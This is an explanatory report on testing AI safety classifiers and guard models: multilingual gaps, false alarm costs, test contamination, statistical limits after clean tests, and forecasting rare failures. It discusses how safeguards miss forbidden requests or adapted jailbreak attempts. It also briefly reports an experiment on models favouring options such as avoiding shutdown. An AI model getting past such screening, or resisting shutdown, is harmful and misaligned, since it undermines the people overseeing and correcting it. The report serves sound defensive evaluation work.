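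Anthropic has published some results by language for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on a general set of harmful requests. The model gave harmless answers 97.84% of the time overall, with little difference among seven languages, including Arabic. The set included subjects such as illegal drugs and self-harm, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers for biology and cybersecurity work. Despite the high overall rate, the model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

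### Experts, translators and technical terms

In a test of the bank's policy, any fluent speaker can check whether a translated question still asks for Maria Keller's address. For an advanced chemistry question, the reviewer has to notice whether the translation changed the substance, quantity or purpose, and then decide whether the policy allows an answer. Few people both speak the language and have the expertise, and a careful test needs at least two such reviewers per language.

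The Forum notes that export control laws can restrict who handles technical material in different countries. This could exclude a qualified chemist who speaks the right language but lives in the wrong country. Each translator, translation service and annotation platform could also leak a dangerous prompt. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could send their requests to Google's and Anthropic's models for translation and checking with little risk because the requests were harmless. A developer with sensitive prompts would have to vet those services first or run its own.

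Technical terms cause errors that a general translator may not notice. Opus 5's rule depends on the difference between source code and a compiled binary. A language may have no settled word for either, or its programmers may use the English terms. If a translator renders both as "the program's code", a permitted request and a forbidden one become the same sentence, and no classifier could get both right. Back-translation might not reveal this error, just as it did not reveal the poor Tamil in RabakBench.

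One remedy is to have experts agree on a list of terms for each language, including the English words that specialists use in practice, before anyone translates the prompts. The tester could then check pairs like this one, where only the deciding term differs. Both sentences are harmless to print, so the pair can also be used to train reviewers who aren't cleared to see the real test.

### Secret items and outside checks

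There are strong reasons to keep the disallowed prompts secret. The Forum points out that the prompts can contain operational details or attack pathways, and publishing them in ten languages would spread those details further. Published prompts also end up in training data, after which a good score may reflect memorization. A translated copy of a public English test may already have this problem, and developers find such leaks harder to detect across languages.

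Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in a test. Native speakers caught the mistranslations in Zhang and colleagues' study because they could read the prompts. With a secret test, the developer that chose the prompts and set the labels has an interest in the result.

The Astra card shows why a second set of prompts can matter. On OpenAI's own biology prompts, the model alone responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), and it answered 97.8% of the benign ones without refusing too much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on its own prompts. That version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The two tests used different prompts and measures, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment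 of Sol that the answers it thought should have been refused varied in risk. Still, both kinds of error would have seemed rarer to a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures.

SecureBio's role suggests a compromise in which vetted outsiders run secret tests and the public sees the totals. OpenAI also gave four private organisations access for testing, including information about which stage had blocked a request. But OpenAI reported all of these results in its own card, and it did not give the number or languages of the prompts in SecureBio's safeguard test. The Forum sees government AI safety institutes as natural partners because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. An institute that could publish without the developer's approval would be a better check than a contractor.

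Developers could publish much more about their tests without releasing any dangerous prompts. For each language, they could report the number of prompts, the rates of missed dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged harmless ones, how often raters disagreed, and the share of translations that reviewers rejected. The most serious objection is that attackers could use a table of miss rates to choose a language. A developer could address this by reporting the weakest languages to a government institute first and publishing the table after fixing the screening.

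Publishing prompts that test for false positives usually carries little risk. A test of whether a service wrongly blocks Swahili-speaking students needs only questions that anyone may ask, such as how vaccines work or how to choose a strong password. Developers could publish these prompts in every language they support, and outsiders could run them without special access. Questions very close to the line between allowed and blocked requests might still have to stay private because they would reveal where that line is.

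### The cost to legitimate users

Because disallowed requests are rare, even a good classifier is wrong about most of the people it stops. Suppose one request in 10,000 is disallowed and the classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. These figures are illustrative, not any developer's. Now suppose the false positive rate rises to 6% for users of one language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured a rise of the same size, 5 percentage points, for one guard when requests were in Amharic, though that guard started from a much higher rate.

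| Per million requests | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Disallowed requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Permitted requests flagged | 9,999 | 59,994 |
| Share of flagged requests that are disallowed | 0.94% | 0.16% |

The last row comes from the formula

share disallowed = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of all requests that are disallowed, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. In the first column, the service stops about 105 permitted requests for each disallowed one it catches. In the second, it stops about 632. For half of the flagged requests to be disallowed, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%.

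Counting only misses would give the two columns the same score, and averaging over all users could also hide the difference. If this language accounted for 2% of permitted requests and the false positive rate for every other language stayed at 1%, the overall rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The share of flagged requests that are disallowed depends strongly on π, the share of all requests that are disallowed. A service for security professionals might receive one disallowed request in 100. About 49% of flagged requests would then be disallowed at a false positive rate of 1%, and 14% at a rate of 6%. Developers rarely publish π, and they can only estimate it because nobody knows how many disallowed requests the screening missed.

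The chance of being wrongly blocked also rises with the number of requests. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 permitted requests has about a 40% chance of at least one block at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 95% chance at 6%. In practice, errors cluster by subject, so a microbiologist may be blocked every day and a cook never.

The difference grows if the service acts on repeated flags. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a setting in which Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose its thresholds, but suppose a service reviewed every account with at least three flags in 50 requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would review 1.4% of innocent users. At 6%, it would review 58%. A sixfold rise in false positives would make an innocent user about 40 times as likely to face a review. A service should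 check the flag rate among ordinary users of each language before it uses such a rule.

Safeguards already get in the way of legitimate users who write in English. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for many cyber defenders across frontier models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests with safeguards off, but performed comparably with them on, so the public got little of the improvement.

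Stopping 105 permitted requests to catch one disallowed request could be reasonable if that request might have led to many deaths, but would be absurd if it only asked about a bank's opening hours. Blocking is easier to justify if it delays the user by only a few seconds, or if the developer can narrow what it forbids. Anthropic claims that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than before, according to thezvi. If the service in the first column could cut its flags by that much and still catch 95 disallowed requests, about 6% of flagged requests would be disallowed instead of 0.94%. However, Anthropic achieved part of its reduction by permitting requests that it had previously blocked, so it changed the policy as well as the classifier.

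Approved access is the other way to reduce the burden of false alarms, and it helps most where the classifier is least accurate. A vetted laboratory in Nairobi with fewer restrictions would lose less time to false alarms on Swahili prompts. But a student in the same city may have no institution to vouch for her, and even an individual approved for Daybreak Blue gets the standard safeguards on Astra.

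## Familiar and unfamiliar test prompts: a study of ten guard models

OpenAI reported that Astra made more errors on SecureBio's prompts than on OpenAI's own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger difference of this kind. Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open-weight guard models on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new.

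Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The drop barely shows in the overall score because most of the prompts were public. If their share is s, then

91.0s + 33.8(1 − s) = 85.3,

so s = 51.5/57.2, or about 90%. The paper's counts agree, since 1,300/1,445 is also 90%. In whole prompts, the guard got 1,183 of the public ones and 49 of the new ones right. If it had got every new prompt wrong, its overall accuracy would still have been 82%.

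One of the paper's tables lists sources that add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The table probably includes 100 harmless prompts that the study didn't use, from the public test set JailbreakBench, because the paper's other totals (935 forbidden prompts and 510 permitted ones) are only correct without them. In that case, all 500 permitted public prompts were ordinary conversation, and none were written to resemble forbidden requests. The false positive rates are therefore probably lower than they would be on harder permitted prompts.

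### Accuracy gaps and recall

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, scoring 56.2% on public prompts and 49.7% on new ones. Young concludes that it generalises best and may suit services that expect unfamiliar requests, although random guessing would score about 50% on both sets and have no gap. The model also allowed only 65.7% of the permitted prompts, so it could block about a third of a bank's ordinary queries.

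The gaps are also hard to compare because the two sets have different mixes of labels. The public set has 800 forbidden prompts and 500 permitted ones, while the new set has 135 forbidden and 10 permitted. A guard that allowed everything would score 38.5% on the first and 6.9% on the second, a gap of almost 32 points.

Recall avoids this problem. The paper doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but its totals are enough to calculate a range for each. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 204 of the 935 forbidden prompts and classified 36 new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those 36 were permitted, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new forbidden prompts and between 168 and 178 of the 800 public ones. The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation for each guard.

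| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Gap (points) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
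| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 83–85 | 37–48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Allows everything | 38.5 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |

(WildGuard's published figures don't quite add up, so its range is wider. Young gives no separate scores for the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard.)

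Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of forbidden prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap comes from the mix of labels. Young's claim that every guard got substantially worse on new prompts is therefore too strong, but the three guards that did best on public prompts did get substantially worse. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to about a third, and WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B each lost at least 30 points.

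Some errors came from a guard answering a prompt instead of classifying it. When a prompt asked Granite Guardian 3.2 5B to describe its checks on financial transactions, it replied as if it were a bank. Young found responses of this kind in 11.1% of the guard's output. Young probably counted unreadable responses as errors, which may be why the paper says in one place that this guard allowed 12.5% of forbidden prompts and implies elsewhere that it got half of them wrong.

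### Possible reasons for the drop

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common ways that test questions get into training data. Developers collect web pages that contain the questions, or people type them into a chatbot whose logs are later used for training. Researchers also train on public tests deliberately. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on JailbreakBench and tests on other datasets. That is sound practice, but a guard trained this way would have an advantage on Young's public set.

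*Baszta* (2026) reports that the training data for a Polish safety classifier contained 899 of the 900 texts in the PL-Guard test, so the developers left that test out of their results. Outsiders can't check every guard model for such overlap because, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes, developers keep some training data private.

Qwen3Guard could also have learned surface cues without memorising any test prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes giving language models keywords for each forbidden subject and asking them to write prompts containing those keywords. To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team added pairs of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts. But in the report's example, the two prompts differ only in what the user wants to make, so a guard could classify both correctly from that one word. A guard that relies on such words would do worse on Young's new prompts,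 which are less blunt than the public ones.

The new prompts may instead be harder, or their labels may not match the guards' policies. In one prompt, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The right answer depends on the shop's returns policy, which a general guard model doesn't have. In another, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix, which is a request for ordinary safety advice. Young's error table indicates that the study counted allowing such prompts as misses. The paper reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts, but the annotators may have agreed on rules that the guards were never given.

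The public set may also have suited Qwen3Guard's policy unusually well. Of the 800 forbidden public prompts, 700 came from collections of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and Qwen3Guard has a separate category for these. Young doesn't explain how the study scored the guard's third label, "controversial". If the study counted that label as "allow", Qwen3Guard's recall on borderline prompts would be lower than in strict mode.

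The study can't separate these explanations because it compares published prompts in a familiar style with new prompts in a different style. A tester would also need the other two combinations, with the same mix of labels in all four groups. Worse results on new prompts written to JailbreakBench's specification would suggest that the guard had memorised the original items, while worse results on published requests rewritten in the unfamiliar style would suggest that it had learned the style. The tester would also have to check every label against the guard's own policy.

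Young, the paper's only author, acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. The set of new prompts is small, over half of it falls into two categories, and Young warns that the selection may favour types expected to defeat guards. Sampling error of about 8 points either way can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but it makes the ranking on new prompts uncertain.

### Holding out a whole dataset

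*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a design that rules out some of these explanations. Fomin works at Zenity, the company behind *Latent Undertow*. The study again tested probes that use a language model's internal numbers. Its 18 public datasets contained about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious.

In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin mixed all the samples, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The probe had therefore trained on other prompts from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. (Two similar datasets counted as one, so there were 17 rounds.)

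With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Both methods use the same pool of prompts with the same labels, so harder prompts can't explain the drop as they might in Young's study. Duplicate prompts probably don't explain it either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, and expects removing them to widen the drop, if anything.

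One likely reason is that datasets are easy to recognise. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can get those right by learning a rule such as "anything formatted like a company email is harmless". A separate classifier identified the source dataset of a sample 96.6% of the time. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that collection, and 17.4% when Fomin held out the whole collection. Although the two figures come from different samples of the emails, a bank whose queries look different from its guard's training data could see a similar jump in false alarms.

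Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that these cues cause the drop. Removing 14 suspicious features from the probe's input changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard fixes improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Each dataset also has its own labelling rules, which a probe can't learn without training on that dataset. The 0.912 figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale, so part of the drop could come from the pooling.

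Holding out one dataset may also be too easy a test, because a similar one may remain in the training data. The collection includes two datasets of plain harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both.

Other detectors also perform poorly on unfamiliar datasets. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. In one set of tests, an ordinary classifier wrongly flagged an average of 47% of harmless prompts. A new method reduced this to 33% but increased the share of malicious prompts missed from 17% to 26%. More varied training data does not reliably help. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), it improved recall on some unfamiliar datasets but barely changed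 or reduced it on others.

### What rewrites inherit

Ten rewrites of each of 100 seed prompts make 1,000 texts but cover only 100 requests. If a guard has memorised the seeds, it may also recognise the rewrites. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions from training data doesn't end contamination, because paraphrases and discussions of the questions can still lead a model to the answers. A low flip rate on rewrites of JailbreakBench could therefore reflect only the guard's familiarity with JailbreakBench.

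Rewrites also reflect the traits of the model that wrote them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation, mainly from languages with little training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts, and all three translated them. When each model also judged the translations of its own texts, it ranked itself first on average. When a separate program judged them, each model still had a smaller advantage on its own texts (0.09 to 0.24 of a rank, compared with 0.26 to 0.55). The instructions had asked for variety, but each model's texts resembled one another even when their topics differed.

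Two tests on software questions didn't find this favouritism. *DevBench* (2026) compared programming tasks written by three models and found that the tested models ranked in nearly the same order on each set. In *SemVerBench* (2026), no model did significantly better on questions written by its own family, but they all did poorly on the same kinds of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

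Using several generators can therefore reduce favouritism but still miss the kinds of prompt that none of them writes well. If none of them writes natural Singlish, adding another with the same gap won't produce "Maria Keller stay where ah?" Asking for a different style may not help much either. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when language models rewrote texts, the texts became more uniform in complexity under every instruction tested.

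The rewriting model can also be too similar to the guard. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), a detector trained on text from one small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.95 on text from another Qwen model, the highest of any pairing in the study. Qwen models wrote some of Qwen3Guard's training answers and labelled much of its data, so paraphrases that one Qwen model wrote and filtered, like those in the Qualcomm study, could be unusually easy for Qwen3Guard.

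### Keeping a test unfamiliar

A bank that trains its own classifier should divide the seed prompts into training and test groups before anyone rewrites them. If it divides the finished rewrites instead, one paraphrase of the question about Maria Keller may end up in the training data and another in the test. Holding out a whole source would be better still, for example by training on call-centre transcripts and testing on messages from the bank's app. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) does something similar with a guard trained on public datasets, testing it partly on datasets not used in its training.

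The bank should also search the training data for exact and near copies of the test prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s developers had compared candidate training texts with the Aegis 2.0 test set, but a later audit still found that 21.3% of the test prompts overlapped with the training data. The stage that supplied most of the training data had removed only exact matches of whole messages and flagged near matches for review. A stricter rule would have removed too many useful harmless examples.

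The bank could generate the rewrites with several models from outside the guard's family and report the results for each separately. If one model's rewrites cause far fewer flips than the others', they may resemble the guard's training data. Human writers can supply wording that no model produces, as the native speakers who tested LionGuard 2 did. The bank needs several writers because one person's style can also become a cue. They should write enough permitted queries to measure false alarms. Someone else should label the queries under the bank's policy before the bank runs the guard on them.

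Keeping the test private prevents it from spreading across the web, but a bank that sends its test to a hosted guard gives the provider a copy. The bank therefore needs either an agreement that the provider won't train on the queries or a guard it can run itself. *GuardNet* (2026) also recommends keeping test sets separate and auditing them, after finding that a widely used detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data.

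Even a private test becomes familiar if developers keep adjusting the guard to improve its score. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes generating new exam problems to avoid this, and a bank can do the same with recent customer queries. The new queries may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the bank should keep some old queries in each round and also run the previous version of the guard on the new ones. If both versions score about the same on the new queries, a lower score than in the previous round is probably due to the queries. A fixed set of prompts still overstates a guard's protection against people who adapt to what it blocks.

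## How much a test with no misses proves

Even a new, private test contains a limited number of queries, so a perfect score can be partly luck. LionGuard 2 caught all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, but a classifier that misses 2% of such prompts would also catch all 100 about 13% of the time.

### The upper limit after a clean test

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of disallowed queries and a tester draws n of them at random. The classifier catches each one with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

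(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The exact limit is 2.95% for n = 100 and 0.30% for n = 1,000.

LionGuard 2's perfect score is therefore consistent with a miss rate of almost 3%. If a bank's classifier with the same result received 10,000 similar forbidden queries, it could let about 295 through. The same limit applies to false alarms, so a classifier that blocked none of 100 safe prompts could still block about 290 of the bank's 9,900 permitted queries.

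Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent queries without a miss. A test with a single miss is still useful, since one miss in 100 queries raises the upper limit on the miss rate only from 2.95% to 4.7%.

The 2.95% limit means that if the miss rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no misses. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that kind of probability, a tester has to assume something about the miss rate before the test. If the tester assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 2.92%.

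The usual 95% confidence interval fails when a test has no misses. Its formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed miss rate and n is the number of prompts, so the interval has zero width when p̂ is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the formula also does badly on small tests with some errors. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test results at random, has the same problem, because every resample of 100 catches is also 100 catches. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, which runs from 0 to 3.7% for no misses in 100. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% limit of about 3%, partly because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

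Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies when an LLM judge scores a whole system. If the judge detects only 80% of misses, the upper limit on the miss rate after 100 clean trials rises from 2.95% to 2.95/0.8, or about 3.7%.

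The limit also applies only to a wider population of queries that the test represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. LionGuard 2's miss rate on the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests was zero. The 2.95% is a limit on its miss rate for similar prompts, and it assumes that the 100 are a random sample of such prompts. People wrote the 100 to be blunt, so they are at best a sample of blunt prompts.

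### Why 2,000 rewrites can count as 190

Rewrites of one seed prompt are not independent trials. A classifier that recognises the question about Maria Keller's address in one wording will probably recognise it in another, so the twentieth rewrite adds much less information than a new question would.

Let r be the correlation between the results of two rewrites of the same seed. If r is 0, they are as independent as rewrites of different seeds. If r is 1, all rewrites of a seed pass or fail together. With m rewrites per seed and n trials in total, the variance of the measured miss rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent trials. The test is therefore worth

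effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 100 seeds, 20 rewrites of each and r = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 2,000 trials are therefore equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and the approximate upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses rises from 0.15% to 1.6%.

The table shows other ways to spend 2,000 trials, again with r = 0.5.

| Seeds | Rewrites per seed | Effective sample size | Limit after no misses |
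|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,333 | 0.22% |
| 400 | 5 | 667 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 20 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 7.3% |

Adding rewrites soon stops helping. At r = 0.5, 100 seeds can never count for more than 200 independent trials, however many rewrites the tester makes of each. New seeds take more work, because someone has to write and label them, but they keep lowering the limit on the miss rate.

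A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In Bassani and Sanchez's typo test, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 47 of 500 misspelled texts, and those misses came from 20 of the 100 prompts. The correlation was between about 0.3 and 0.7, depending on how the misses were spread across the 20 prompts. For a test of 2,000 rewrites with no misses, that range gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1% to 2%.

A tester can't estimate r from a test with no misses, because there are no misses to show whether they cluster. The tester has to use a value from another classifier or an earlier version, which may not fit. The safe alternative is to count only seeds. If none of 100 independent seeds had a miss among its rewrites, the limit is 2.95% whatever r is. This is also the limit on the share of seeds for which at least one of the 20 rewrites would get through.

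### Clustering by seed

When a test does have misses, the results themselves show how strongly they cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A standard error measures how much an average would vary from one random test set to another. Let s_ic be 1 if the classifier catches rewrite i of seed c and 0 if it misses it, and let s̄ be the average. Then

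SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every pair of rewrites that share a seed. A pair adds to it when both results are above average or both below, and subtracts from it when they differ. If results within a seed are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

One of Miller's examples, MGSM, is close to a translation test because it has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. For Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Variance grows with the square of the standard error, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as 2,500/1.88², or about 700, independent questions. This implies an r of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

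Running each query several times averages out the classifier's random variation but, like extra rewrites, adds no new queries. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, repeats could cut the variance by at most two thirds.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were also too narrow when a test had few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every test size. When there are no misses, every term in Miller's formula is zero, so the test still needs the limit based on counting seeds. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors for tests of language models.

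### LinguaGuardBench's 58 requests

In LinguaGuardBench, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen 3.8 27B and AgentDoG 4B each caught all 352 unsafe steps after the original English requests, and again after each of the six English rewordings and five translations. Each guard therefore made 4,224 decisions without a miss, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.07% on the miss rate.

But the 4,224 decisions concern only 352 different actions, since the rewrites changed the request and not the action. Counting each action once raises the limit to 0.85%. The actions also come from at most 58 different requests, and counting only those raises it to at least 5.0%. The true uncertainty is somewhere between these last two figures, depending on how alike the steps within a request are. (The three guards also blocked between 30% and 67% of the safe steps, so their perfect recall was expensive.)

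The same problem probably makes the benchmark's confidence intervals too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge. They resampled the 589 runs 1,000 times, which accounts for similarity between steps within a run but not between runs that share a request. On average, about ten runs share each request, so if one Turkish translation causes a guard to make an error, it can do so in all ten.

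Nemotron 3 Nano 4B blocked none of one request's 24 steps in English, but about 15 of them (62%) in Swahili. Over the whole benchmark, the guard blocked about 28 more steps in Swahili than in English, so this request accounts for roughly half of the net increase. A bootstrap that redraws runs will include some of this request's steps in nearly every sample. If it redrew whole requests instead, about 36% of samples would omit this one, and the measured effect would vary much more.

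The 1,220 steps average 21 per request. Even a correlation of 0.05 between steps from the same request would reduce the effective sample size to about 610. Demirkiran and Ernstberger have released every decision, so anyone could recalculate the intervals after grouping the steps by request.

### Splitting the results by language and rewrite type

Splitting the results by language and rewrite type can show where screening is weak, but it leaves fewer trials in each group. Suppose the 20 rewrites of each of the 100 seeds cover every combination of five languages and four rewrite types. Each of the 20 combinations then has 100 trials, one per seed. If there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 2.95% for each combination, compared with 1.6% for the whole test.

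*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes applying the rule of three to subgroups of patients in this way. Small subgroups give very weak limits. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics benchmark of about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a cell has two disallowed queries and the screen catches both, the true miss rate could still be as high as 78%.

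The 2.95% limit also applies to only one cell at a time. To cover all 20 cells together with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the 5% error allowance by 20 (a Bonferroni correction). This raises each cell's limit to 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%.

Chance also produces differences between cells that are equally good. Suppose the true miss rate is 2% in all 20 cells. On average, two or three cells will have no misses. If the cells are independent, there is also about a 65% chance that at least one will have five or more. A report could then praise the classifier's perfect score on Spanish paraphrases and warn about its results on misspelled German, when the difference is due to chance. Significance tests don't remove this problem if the tester runs many of them. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of equally good cells have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding.

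LinguaGuardBench has two error rates for each of 77 combinations of guard and language, which makes 154 comparisons. Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't describe a correction for making so many. A Bonferroni correction would require intervals with 99.97% confidence, and 1,000 redraws are too few to estimate limits that extreme. The 39 combinations with a significant change are far more than chance would produce, so the general finding that translation affects these guards is well supported. Any single entry in the table is much less certain, especially because the intervals are already too narrow.

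A strict correction makes false findings rarer but also hides real weaknesses, so it is a poor choice when the purpose is to find languages that need work. A bank could instead treat its first test as a search, choose the three weakest cells, and test only those again with new seeds. A weakness due to luck will usually disappear in the second test. The bank should also compare languages on the same seeds. Miller shows that measuring the difference on each question removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others.

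### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A limit of 0.30% still allows up to 300 misses in 100,000 disallowed queries, and a tester can rarely run a test as large as a service's traffic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at the scale of real traffic from a small test that may contain none.

The four-step method relies on the randomness of language models' answers. A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply one time in 500, so the probability of a bad answer is more informative than a single pass or fail.

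1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, by sampling many answers or reading the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest p among n queries.

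On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so the factor is two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.07, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is p = 4.6%. For the worst of 100,000, it is 12.9%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 harmful requests to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

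A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error in absolute terms was under 2 percentage points. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model various jobs and personalities and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small test made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

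The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to what the model refuses. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern that holds for the most extreme scores. Rewrites can easily break the last assumption, because the ten highest scores might all come from rewrites of one seed. A tester could keep only the highest-scoring rewrite of each seed, but the forecast would then apply to new seeds with the same number of rewrites, not to single queries.

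Jones and colleagues tested models that answer queries, not screening classifiers. Many classifiers give the same result each time for the same query, so a tester learns nothing by sampling them repeatedly, but might be able to use their scores instead. Suppose two classifiers with a threshold of 0.50 both catch 100 forbidden queries, and the lowest score is 0.52 for one and 0.95 for the other. The first is probably closer to a miss. It is still an open question whether those scores follow a line that a tester can extend.

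### Rewrites the test leaves out

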